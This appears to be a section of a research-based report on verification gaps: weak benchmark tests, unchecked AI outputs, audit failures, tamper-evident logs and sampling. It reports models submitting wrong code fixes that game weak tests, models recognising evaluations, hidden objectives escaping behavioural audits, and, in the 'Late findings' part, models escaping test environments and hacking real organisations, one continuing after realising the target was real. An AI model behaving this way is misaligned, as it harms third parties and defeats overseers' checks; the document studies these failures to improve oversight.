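A program can receive far more inputs than anyone could test. If each bug affected only one or two random inputs, the formula implies that 40 tests would be almost worthless. Tests work as well as they do because most bugs affect many inputs and because testers choose cases where they expect trouble. The bugs that remain tend to involve cases nobody thought of.

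Writing more tests is one way to estimate how many errors remain undetected. Gupta and Joshi report using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, the set of small programming tasks discussed under false acceptance. The largest drop in models' measured success was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the measure allowed.

Tests for larger programs have similar gaps. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, all written by the top 30 agents on its leaderboard. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the changes, almost one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The developers who fixed each issue had written the original tests, and they needed to check only their own fix. SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, had weak tests about as often,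 so difficult tasks don't guarantee thorough checks.

Yu and colleagues separate code that no test runs from code that the tests run without exposing the fault. Tools that measure "code coverage", the share of lines that the tests run, can find only the first kind. In one task, the program had to pass a database password to a function that accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so it ran the relevant line but didn't check what would happen to a password stored as a number. As a result, 25 code changes that would fail with such a password passed the test.

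It is debatable whether those 25 changes are wrong, because the paper's summary of the task doesn't mention numeric passwords. Stronger tests can reject good work, as the larger MBPP suite did in Zhang's study. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening tests that were too specific to the developers' own fix, but the true share of bad changes could still be lower than one in five. It could also be higher, because the stronger tests also have gaps.

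Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model look for wrong changes that the same benchmark's tests would accept. With Claude Sonnet 4, the tests for 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted a change that behaved differently from the developers' fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. The result therefore depends on the model used for the search as well as on the tests. An earlier attempt to strengthen the whole benchmark had improved the tests for only 10 of its 500 tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues improved them for about half, so a short list of known gaps may only mean that the search was not thorough.

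Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5% from an earlier version of Rajan's audit. According to the current version, the rate would be 28.6% if it included three tasks where the only "wrong" changes that passed were actually the correct fix. The corrected figures still need some care, because the 49 tasks come from only two software projects and behaving differently from the developers' fix isn't always an error. With Sonnet 5.5, only 21.8% of tasks had a difference that affected an input described in the issue.

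These changes were deliberate attempts to get past the tests. Rajan examined changes made without such an attempt, in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained on changes that had passed their tests. Of 873 such changes, 6.9% were wrong fixes according to one model's review, and combining that review with a second model's gives between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on the method. No person labelled any of the changes. One of the wrong fixes loaded only 400 of the 589 required components, and another removed security checks from a login service.

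In security work, a benchmark may test a repair with a single example of the attack it has to stop, and a change can block that example without fixing the underlying weakness. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, 2026) added tests based on the developers' own for 112 historical bugs. Models passed few of these added tests. Newer models were increasingly good at suppressing the symptom but did only slightly better on the added tests. Some repairs may have failed because they followed a different design from the developers', so the result probably reflects both coverage failures in the original tests and false rejections by the added ones.

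### Kinds of case the test doesn't contain

METR's time-horizon estimates show what happens when a test has too few cases of a certain kind. According to METR (2026), its suite had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, and none took longer than 30 hours. This shortage of long tasks is the reason for the 16-hour warning in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Long tasks are expensive to add. METR hires programmers and times them, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains, so each measurement of a 16-hour task takes two working days of a skilled person's time.

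The time horizon is the task length at which a logistic curve gives a 50% chance of success. On this curve, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by a fixed amount. For a model that completes 80% of eight-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at about 21 hours if each doubling lowers the log-odds by 1, and at about 55 hours if each doubling lowers them by 0.5. Results on longer tasks would show which curve is more accurate, but if the suite has only five tasks in that range, one more success raises the measured rate there by 20 percentage points.

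With so little evidence from the longest tasks, the estimate depends largely on other parts of the data. METR found that the curve is very sensitive to performance on very easy tasks. A few failures on those tasks flatten the curve, which can raise the estimated 50% horizon. Reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The choice of tasks matters even more and often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, we can conclude that its horizon is at least that long, but we can't tell from the data how much longer.

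Adding longer tasks to a benchmark doesn't cover the kinds of work it leaves out. Most of the tasks in METR's original study involved software and research. METR (2026) noted in January that when it applied the same method to other fields, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. A model with a ten-hour horizon on software might therefore have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes on those tasks.

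In its November 2026 update, METR tried to fill both gaps. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A suite of only automatically scored tasks could not have revealed either weakness.

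Even a test with the right mix of tasks may not show how a model behaves in use, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored an AUC of 0.83, which means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. This result isn't evidence that the model behaved differently in tests, and newer models may be better or worse at recognising them.

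*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, cites more recent data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which suggest much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks selecting for tasks a machine can score, while real work is messier. That seems plausible, but the staff also chose which tasks to give to AI, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

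### Outputs and years that nobody checks

In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the court described what followed in its sanctions opinion, *Mata v. Avianca*. Anyone who searched for the cases in a legal database would have found within minutes that they didn't exist. *Evaluation Blindness* attributes the failure to a review process that could not distinguish real case names from invented ones, but that is true only of reading the brief, where the names looked normal. The paper distinguishes faults that no available check could detect from faults that people miss because they never used a check they had, and the invented cases belong in the second group.

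The same paper describes a chatbot that told an Air Canada passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline had no such policy, and the system did not compare the chatbot's answers with the airline's policies before customers saw them. A tribunal held the airline liable. A chatbot answers thousands of people within seconds, so nobody can read each reply first, and an automatic comparison may be the only practical check.

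Medical devices are checked before release, but it is often unclear whether anyone monitors them afterwards. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The documents for only 62 of them (9.0%) contained a prospective post-market study, which is planned in advance to follow a device in use. The share of devices being monitored may be higher, because a manufacturer could monitor a device without saying so in these documents.

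A device can get worse after release even if its software stays the same. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of a program that reads MRI images, which may become less accurate when the hospital replaces its scanner with a more powerful one. Existing surveillance concentrates on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, so a program that misses slightly more tumours than before might never trigger a report.

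This makes the low rate of reported problems hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reports of adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates are lower than those for other devices cleared by the same route. The AI devices may be safer, or fewer people may be looking for their errors. *From Bench to Bedside* discusses draft FDA guidance from 2025, which says that manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after release.

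### Is it rational to skip the check?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers an economic explanation for unchecked work. Computing power keeps making generation cheaper, but verification doesn't get cheaper nearly as fast because it depends on human time. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify therefore widens. Firms find it profitable to release unverified work, and part of the resulting harm falls on others.

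A simplified version shows which parts of the argument matter most. Let $e$ be the chance that an output contains a serious error, $d$ the chance that a check catches it, $H$ the part of the harm that the firm itself would bear, and $c$ the cost of the check. The firm gains from checking if

$$e\,d\,H > c$$

Suppose 2% of outputs contain an error, and each error does $10,000 of harm, of which the firm bears $1,000. A $50 check that always catches the error would save the firm only $20 per output on average, so the firm skips it. Counting everyone's losses, the check would save $200 per output, four times its cost.

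The cost of generation doesn't appear in this condition. If each output is as risky as before, cheaper generation gives no reason to stop checking it. But cheaper generation increases the number of outputs. A team that can check 80 a week covers 80% of the work when there are 100 outputs a week and 8% when there are 1,000. The firm could hire more reviewers, but it has little reason to if most of the harm falls on others, and some fields may not have enough experts.

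The lawyer's case doesn't fit this explanation well. Looking up six citations takes little effort, and the lawyer faced the sanctions himself. Catalini and colleagues regard this kind of work, which is easy to automate and feasible to verify, as safe. A mistaken belief about $e$ is a better explanation, because someone who thinks the tool can't invent a case has no reason to check, however easy checking is. The facts that might correct such a belief often arrive late. *Evaluation Blindness* classes 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months afterwards.

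Catalini and colleagues also argue that chat was among the first widely used AI products because people can verify its output in seconds. That may be true of a rewritten email, but the invented cases and the invented discount both came from chat, and they looked finished because they were easy to read.

Medical devices fit the theory better in one respect, since patients bear much of the harm when nobody monitors performance. But the benefit-risk study includes devices from as early as 1995, long before the cost of generating outputs fell. Expensive monitoring and weak obligations seem enough to explain why so few documents mention a study.

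Rajan's audit is mixed evidence on whether verification has to stay expensive. The model calls for finding and confirming weak tests on 49 tasks cost $14.36, so at least some checks get cheaper along with generation. But the method required a correct fix that developers had already written, to compare with. Repairs cost much more. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes each, and Rajan still found wrong changes that passed in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. Having a language model do the repairs was cheaper, but 61.9% of the new tests it wrote rejected the correct fix.

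The theory predicts that people check a smaller share of work as generation gets cheaper, but none of these cases shows whether this has happened. The theory is most convincing for a firm that has far more output than its reviewers can read and little liability for mistakes.

### Stating and narrowing the gaps

The simplest remedy is to say, next to the verdict, what nobody examined. "Passed; 5 of 80 claims checked, chosen at random" is much more informative than "passed". METR did something similar in its original study, which listed five ways its tasks differ from real work. For example, a machine can score all the tasks, none involves other AI agents, and very few penalize a single mistake. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin credits METR for this list but complains that readers draw large conclusions from the graph anyway. Most of them probably never saw the list, because people share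 the graph without the paper. A list also can't include gaps that its author doesn't know about.

Another option is to shorten outputs, which Bańka and Chudziak recommend when there is no capacity for more checks. This saves work only if the total number of claims falls. Splitting an 80-claim report into eight reports of 10 claims, each with five checks, still takes 40 checks, as many as the long report needed for 80% confidence. Asking a model to leave out background that nobody will use does reduce the total, as does asking it to change only the code the task requires.

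When there isn't enough time to check everything, it makes sense to start where an error would do the most harm. Suppose ten of the 80 claims in a medical report are drug doses. Five random checks have a 6% chance of including any particular wrong dose, while checking all ten doses is certain to include it. But the other 70 claims then go unexamined, and the results don't show how many of those are wrong. A model in training can also come to neglect whatever the verifier doesn't check, as in the experiment by Moya and colleagues where the verifier checked only the last two digits. Keeping a few random checks reduces both problems.

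Finally, the absence of a verdict should never count as a pass. The Terminal-Bench tasks that Yin and colleagues had to drop broke this rule by counting skipped tests as successes. Konrad and colleagues propose a version of the rule for deciding whether to use an AI system. They list six requirements, including a defined area of use, monitoring after release, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawing the system, and would withhold approval if any one were missing. If the requirements were averaged into a single score instead, excellent test results could make up for having no monitoring.

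The rule has drawbacks, which may be why people break it. Applied strictly, it would block any medical device without adequate monitoring, including some that help patients. The team that can check only 80 of its 1,000 weekly outputs would have to hold back the other 920. The team would then have to generate less, or decide openly which outputs are harmless enough to release unchecked.

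## Audit failure: when the review of checking cannot find its errors

An audit examines the checking rather than the output. For the billing program, an auditor later determines whether the verdicts could be trusted by finding out which tests ran, who released a change that had failed, and whether people followed rules such as "no verdict, no release."

An audit failure does not harm customers directly, but it lets the other failures continue. It can happen because nobody recorded the check, the record is wrong or altered, the auditor lacks access or independence, or the audit procedure is faulty. Even a correct finding can arrive late or change nothing.

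### Missing records

Sometimes a checking system has no code to keep a record. In other cases the code exists, but the program continues as normal when it fails. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which describes a tool that scans programs for concealed failures, gives the example of a function that tries to save some data, catches the error when saving fails, and returns "ok" anyway. If the data was the record of a verdict, the output is released with a pass that nobody can trace.

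One of the scanner's 15 checks looks for code that keeps running after it loses audit evidence. Across all the checks, the scanner reported 0.435 serious problems per file in 955 files attributed to AI, and 0.242 in 955 files by human programmers. These figures are weak evidence about logging in particular, because they cover every kind of concealed failure and come from the scanner's own rules. A language model looking for the same problems reported about one for every 44 the scanner reported. Parris takes this as a sign that the model overlooks them, but it would also happen if the scanner flagged too much.

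The obvious remedy is to treat a failure to record as a failure of the check, so that an output without a stored record can't pass. But a full disk then stops every release, so teams are tempted to let the program continue without recording.

### Wrong and alterable records

In June 2026 police in Plymouth, Minnesota, stopped the journalist Joel Feder because cameras had flagged his car's licence plate as stolen. His plate was 34 10 DTM, with the "10" in small characters, and the stolen plate was 34 03 DTM. Schneier (2026) relates in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* that the police report left out the small number and the cameras didn't register it, so both plates became 34 DTM. In a statement reported in CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen*, the local police chief traced the error to the plate's first entry in a national database.

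The camera's reading matched the database, so an auditor who compared the two again would have missed the error. To find it, the auditor would have had to check the physical plates or go back to the original theft.

The British Post Office made the same mistake on a much larger scale with Horizon, the accounting system that its branches used from 1999. Discrepancies in Horizon's accounts led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran branches. *Evaluation Blindness* uses the case to show that logging and auditing are not enough, because the Post Office did both but treated the system's output as the truth. (Horizon was conventional software, although the paper counts it as an AI failure.)

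In 2019 the High Court found that staff at Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, could also change branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing. Anyone who disputed a shortfall therefore had to argue against evidence produced by the system in dispute.

Reviewers usually need an independent reference to find an error of this kind. *Evaluation Blindness* gives an example from a widely used library for training language models. One line of code used an average over a whole response where the method required a separate value for each token (a word or part of a word). The training records looked normal throughout. A contributor found the fault by comparing the code with another developer's published specification.

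### Auditors without enough access

Some claims are hard to audit because an outsider can't see the relevant evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that AI laws and guidelines increasingly presume there is evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while outside evaluators usually see only its outputs. A model that hides an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. The argument has the same form as the proof by Moya and colleagues that the training record can't in general expose accepted errors.

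The argument is strongest if the model hides its objective perfectly. Suppose instead that a series of tests would reveal a hidden objective 30% of the time. If the auditor starts at even odds, a clean result is some evidence, since it raises the probability of no hidden objective from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.7), or about 59%. However, nobody knows whether the true detection rate is 30% or 3%.

Seth and Sankarapu also try to show how widespread the problem is. For each of 21 instruments (laws, guidelines and company frameworks), they compare the level of access assumed by the evidence it accepts with the level outside evaluators routinely get. Their scale has five levels, from lowest to highest: seeing only a model's outputs, reading the developer's documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access, and inspection by a state. An instrument has an "audit gap" if its evidence assumes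 more access than evaluators routinely get. They mark instruments green if there is no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close it, and red if the necessary access isn't available at scale.

The coding doesn't follow this rule. Nine of the instruments are coded as assuming only access to outputs, which evaluators already have, so they should be green. But eight are amber, and Singapore's is only partly green. The United Arab Emirates' strategy is amber without any access level. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is red although it accepts the developer's own reports as evidence. The colours seem to reflect whether the accepted evidence could prove the strongest safety claim that the instrument might imply, and the coders often had to supply that claim.

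Seth and Sankarapu's test of the coding couldn't have changed the result. It moved five contested amber rows towards green, but only for claims that are already easy to verify, and left the claims about hidden objectives unchanged. In the accompanying text, they also count SB-1047, a vetoed Californian bill, twice, which gives four red rows instead of the three in the table. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. One of those was SB-53, which they still describe as having dropped civil penalties, although it provides for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

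They acknowledge that the coding depends partly on value judgments, so the table is best read as an informed opinion about where evidence is thin, and the number of amber or red rows shouldn't be quoted as a measurement. The point about hidden objectives doesn't depend on the coding.

More access to the model would probably help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple classifiers, applied to a model's internal activations, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Such classifiers would still be hard to use where deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

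They propose a pilot in which an outside verifier reproduces such results inside a sealed computing environment to keep the developer's model secret. An independent body would set minimum thresholds beforehand, and the verifier would publish the outcome whatever it was. They think some of this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest.

Publishing results regardless of the outcome would also help make outside evaluators more independent. They currently work under voluntary agreements, so the developer decides who may evaluate and what they may examine. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

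### Faulty audit procedures

An auditor with full access can still use a broken procedure. *Auditing the Audit* examines a common way to audit a benchmark, which is to edit the questions and observe how a model's score changes. Rewording a question shouldn't change the score, whereas reversing its meaning usually should. The study ran such an audit on five safety benchmarks and two small open models, with 200 questions per benchmark, and kept a list of the faults that turned up in its own code. Its main statistic was

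$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{effect of changing the meaning}}{\max(\text{effect of reformatting},\ \text{effect of paraphrasing},\ 0.01)}$$

A high ratio suggests that the score depends more on meaning than on wording. The 0.01 prevents division by zero.

The first of the five failure modes is an edit that silently does nothing. One edit was meant to change the style of the answer labels, but it stored the new style in a field that the scoring program never read. On two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, the model received the original question every time. An unchanged score then looks like robustness. Checking whether the prompts had changed didn't expose the fault at first, because the check used prompts from another program that someone had already repaired. In that program, only 0.2% and 1.8% of the edits had no effect.

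The second failure is in how the audit extracts answers from a model's text. In one case the extraction rule could extract only 44% of the answers, and the program marked the other 56% wrong. When an edit changed how the model phrased its answers, the score changed because the rule could extract more or fewer of them.

The third problem is scoring that doesn't follow the benchmark's own method. CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The audit's program treated the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer, so a model that nearly always preferred stereotypes scored 0.99, which a reader would take for excellent fairness.

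The fourth is a statistical error, ignoring that the same questions appear before and after an edit. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, and an edit makes it lose ten of those and gain none, so its score falls by 5 percentage points. The effect is clear if the auditor compares each question with its own edited version, because the standard error is about 1.5 points, but it looks like noise if the auditor treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, which raises the standard error to about 4.9 points. The study gives only an indirect example, an interval 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5, and does not include a controlled comparison of the two methods.

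In the fifth, the statistic doesn't suit the benchmark. BBQ tests whether a model's answers change with the demographic group in the question, and a fair model's answers shouldn't. One model's answers didn't change at all, which gives a ratio of zero. That could mean the model is perfectly fair or the benchmark is broken. The model was right only 34% of the time with three options, about the rate of guessing, so it may hardly have been using the question.

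The study's most useful example is a fault introduced during a repair. A new scoring program compared the probabilities of two possible answers, but looked only at the model's 50 most likely tokens. Usually neither answer was among them, so the program defaulted to the more common label. Reformatting and paraphrasing then had exactly zero effect, while reversing the meaning appeared to have an effect of 0.2, because it changed the answer key. The formula turned these effects into a ratio of 20, which looked like an excellent result even though the program was ignoring the model's answers.

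*Auditing the Audit* calls these failures invisible in the reported numbers, which is a little too strong, since an effect of exactly zero or an accuracy of 0.99 should make an experienced reader suspicious. The study also can't show how common such faults are. None of its ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six of its proposed quality checks, but none could have, because two of the checks weren't fully in place. It does show that a repair to an audit needs its own test, preferably one that fails on the old code.

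### Late findings and neglected audits

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the transcripts revealed three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the earliest incidents dated from April and that the models had been working on exercises with a fictional scenario.

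IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and sent notifications on 27 July. Two of the organisations hadn't detected the activity.

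In this case, the logged transcripts contained enough evidence to find the intrusions, but the evidence of the earliest incidents was about three months old when the July review found it. The two organisations that had noticed nothing learned of the intrusions from somebody else's log.

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents opened non-public Medicare files. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. Reading logs sooner can shorten the delay between an event and its discovery, but the delay between discovery and notification depends on the company's decisions and on any duty to report.

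Los Angeles police neglected required audits of how staff use data from licence plate readers. These cameras, mounted on police cars and poles, alert officers when a plate matches one on a list of wanted vehicles. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) notes that department policy requires the audits periodically, but the responsible division had issued only one report, in 2022. Another bureau still reviewed staff's search terms every month. "Periodic" is a loose requirement, and the inspector general recommended making the audits annual.

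Policy also requires officers to try to verify an alert before they stop a car. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that they often don't. The inspector general found that the department doesn't fully or accurately document what officers do after an alert, so it is difficult to establish how often they skip this step.

In August and September 2025, officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches for cars that turned out not to be stolen, while 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen cars. About a third of these alerts were therefore wrong about the car. The fault is mostly in the reference list, because many plates stayed on it after police had recovered the car, according to 404 Media. 404 Media describes the 161 as innocent people whom police pulled over, but the inspector general counted alerts, and the records are too incomplete to work out the number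 of stops reliably.

The same review shows that an audit finding can go unresolved for years. In 2020 the California State Auditor recommended that the department add data safeguards to its contracts with camera suppliers. In 2026 the inspector general found that some of the services still had no formal agreement, and made a similar recommendation. This time the department let its contract with one supplier, Flock, expire.

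### What to put in a log

A useful log lets a reviewer reconstruct each decision without relying on anyone's memory. For the billing program, each record would hold at least the following:

| Item | Billing example | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The complete code change | Judge the change again |
| Verifier version | The exact tests, pass mark and results script | Find every verdict that a defect affected |
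| Criterion | "These 40 tests pass" | Compare the criterion with the target |
| Evidence seen | Which tests ran, which were skipped, and their results | Find cases that nobody examined |
| Verdict | Pass, fail or no valid decision, with the time | Separate crashes from rejections |
| Overrides | Who released a rejected change, and why | See whether people follow the rules |

Suppose the team discovers that one version of the results script treated failures as passes. If the log records which version checked each change, the team can find the 300 changes, out of 5,000, that the faulty version checked and recheck only those. Without that record, it has to recheck all 5,000.

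Auditing an LLM judge requires a fuller record, including its prompt, settings and complete response. *Evaluation Blindness* warns that a provider can update a model without telling users, so rerunning the judge may not reproduce the old verdict.

Corrections to an audit also need records. *Auditing the Audit* proposes recording eight items for each fault in an audit, including how somebody discovered it, which results it affected and whether an earlier repair caused it. Two seem especially important: what a reader would have seen and believed at the time, and how much the headline number changed after the repair. Without them, a later reader can't tell which published conclusions to withdraw.

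### Exposing alterations with a chain of hashes

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a mistake in it. A chain of hashes makes this much harder. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length code, and a tiny change to the text produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code under a modern function such as SHA-256.

Let $r_i$ be the $i$-th record in the log and $H$ the hash function. The system computes

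$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

where $\|$ means that the previous hash and the new record are joined into one text. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point. If somebody changes record 400 in a log of 1,000 from "fail" to "pass", the stored value of $h_{400}$ no longer matches the record. Replacing $h_{400}$ creates a mismatch at 401, and so on to the end of the log.

A computer can recalculate all 601 hashes in well under a second, though, and the altered log would then be consistent. So someone the log's owner does not control must hold a copy of the latest hash, which will differ from the recalculated $h_{1000}$. The copy also makes it possible to detect a simpler change, deleting the last 50 records, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

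The outside copy protects only the records that existed when the owner sent it. With one copy a day, somebody could still rewrite the records made since the last one. Sending a hash every few minutes uses almost no bandwidth, because each hash is only 32 bytes. The holder could be a customer, a regulator or a public timestamping service, and doesn't need to see the records.

### What a log can't do, and what it costs

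A chain of hashes protects whatever went into the log, including mistakes. If the billing tests wrongly pass a change, the chain will preserve that wrong result, just as it would have preserved the incomplete licence plate.

The chain also cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. To detect missing events, a reviewer needs a count from a separate source. If the release system shipped 1,000 changes last month and the log contains 993 verdicts, seven releases need an explanation. This comparison fails if the same fault affects both counts, or if people can release changes without going through the release system.

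A log can also go unread, because keeping records is much easier than reading them. Suppose a developer keeps 100,000 transcripts of agents at work, each with 500 megabytes of screenshots. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all 50 terabytes costs about $1,000 a month. Reading the transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, more than eight years of full-time work for one person. So people read a selection or have a model search the rest, and that model will make false acceptances of its own. Text-only records are far smaller, so a team that discards them to save money is probably making a mistake.

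Privacy is a better reason to keep less. A full record of a chatbot's answer may contain a customer's medical history, which any staff with access to the log can read. The Los Angeles cameras read about 210 million plates in two months, nearly all of them irrelevant to any alert. It makes sense to delete most plate readings quickly but keep the records of who searched them and why for much longer, because auditors of police conduct mainly need the search records.

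A system can delete sensitive content and still keep a chain that exposes every missing record, if it stores the content separately and puts only its hash in the chain. The chain remains valid after the content is deleted. However, short texts can be recovered from their hashes by guessing. There are only about 78 billion possible seven-character license plates, and a computer can hash them all within minutes to find the one that matches. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing, and deleting that value along with the content, prevents this. Nobody can recheck a verdict, however, after the evidence for it has been deleted.

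### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, the log must include the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

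These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

Six months would have been long enough for a search like Anthropic's, which went back about three, but far too short for a case like Horizon, in which people were still contesting the records many years later. The three articles also don't require a chain of hashes or set a timetable for reading the logs, so a company could comply with them and still have a log that somebody can alter or that nobody reads.

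California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. A developer that rarely reads its logs can therefore report an incident months after it happens without missing the deadline.

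## Sampling: rechecking a part to estimate the errors in the whole

A team that can't read eight years' worth of transcripts can still recheck some of them and estimate how many errors the rest contain. The estimate depends on how the team picked the sample and whether the recheck is correct.

### Accepted and rejected outputs need separate samples

In the worked example, the verifier accepted 780 of 1,000 code changes, 20 of them bad, and rejected 220, 40 of them good. Suppose the team doesn't know these error counts and rechecks all 220 rejections because engineers have complained about them. It finds the 40 good changes but learns nothing about false acceptance, because the recheck would give the same result whether the accepted changes included 20 bad ones or 200. Appeals against rejections don't reveal false acceptances either.

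The team therefore needs a sample from each group. Suppose it rechecks 60 accepted changes and finds 2 bad ones, then rechecks 60 rejected changes and finds 11 good and 49 bad. Scaled up to the full groups, these results give about 26 bad changes accepted (780 × 2/60) and 180 bad changes rejected (220 × 49/60). The false-acceptance rate is then 26 of the estimated 206 bad changes, or about 13%. The same method gives a false-rejection rate of about 5%.

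The team can estimate the accepted-error share from the accepted sample alone, but it needs both samples to estimate the false-acceptance rate, because that rate's denominator includes the bad changes that the verifier caught. The estimated rate is also sensitive to chance. It would have been 7% if the team had found one bad change among the 60 accepted changes in the sample, and 18% if it had found three.

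### What a clean sample shows

The 60 accepted changes might easily include no bad ones at all. The chance of missing all 20 is

$$\frac{\binom{760}{60}}{\binom{780}{60}} \approx 0.20$$

(This is the formula used earlier for checking some of the claims in a report.) One team in five would find nothing wrong, although 20 bad changes had got through. A team would need to recheck about 108 changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one.

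The rule of three states that if $n$ random checks find no errors, error rates above about $3/n$ can be ruled out with 95% confidence. This is because, if a share $x$ of outputs is bad, the chance of finding no errors is about $(1-x)^n$, which falls to 5% when $x$ is about $3/n$. For 60 checks the limit is 5%, or 39 bad changes among the 780. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read about an operation with no reported complications, and state it for samples larger than 30.

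The limit is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. If a team checks 30 outputs from each of ten equally large groups and finds no errors, the limit for each group is 10%, but the overall limit based on all 300 checks is about 1%.

The rule of three applies to rechecks, and it's easy to apply it to the verifier's own verdicts by mistake. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink, using 100 simulated conversations. The automatic pass/fail gate flagged none of them, while a human reviewer found 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, catching none of 23 defects means the gate probably catches fewer than 13% of such defects. Their table of the gate's recall (the share of defects it catches) also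 includes a limit of 3.7%, based on no flags in 100 conversations. But that limit applies to how often the gate raises an alarm and doesn't measure how many defects it misses.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long used samples to decide whether to accept a whole batch. The team could do the same by rechecking 60 changes and releasing the batch only if all 60 are good. A batch of 780 changes would then pass about 67% of the time if 5 were bad, 20% if 20 were bad, and 4% if 40 were bad. If the team rechecked the entire batch whenever the sample contained an error, and repaired what it found, a batch that started with 20 bad changes would be released with an average of 4. But such a batch would take an average of 636 rechecks, which is close to checking all 780.

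This method, called acceptance sampling, goes back to the 1929 paper by Dodge and Romig. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) contains tables that Bell's inspectors had been using. In double sampling, the inspector draws a second sample only if the first is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Demand for reliable wartime material gave the method a large boost, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), and the wartime plans evolved into Military Standard 105D.

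NIST lists three situations that call for acceptance sampling: the test destroys the item, checking every item costs too much, or checking every item takes too long. Only the last two usually apply to AI outputs. A batch of outputs has no natural boundary, so the team has to define one. It makes sense to start a new batch whenever the model or the verifier changes.

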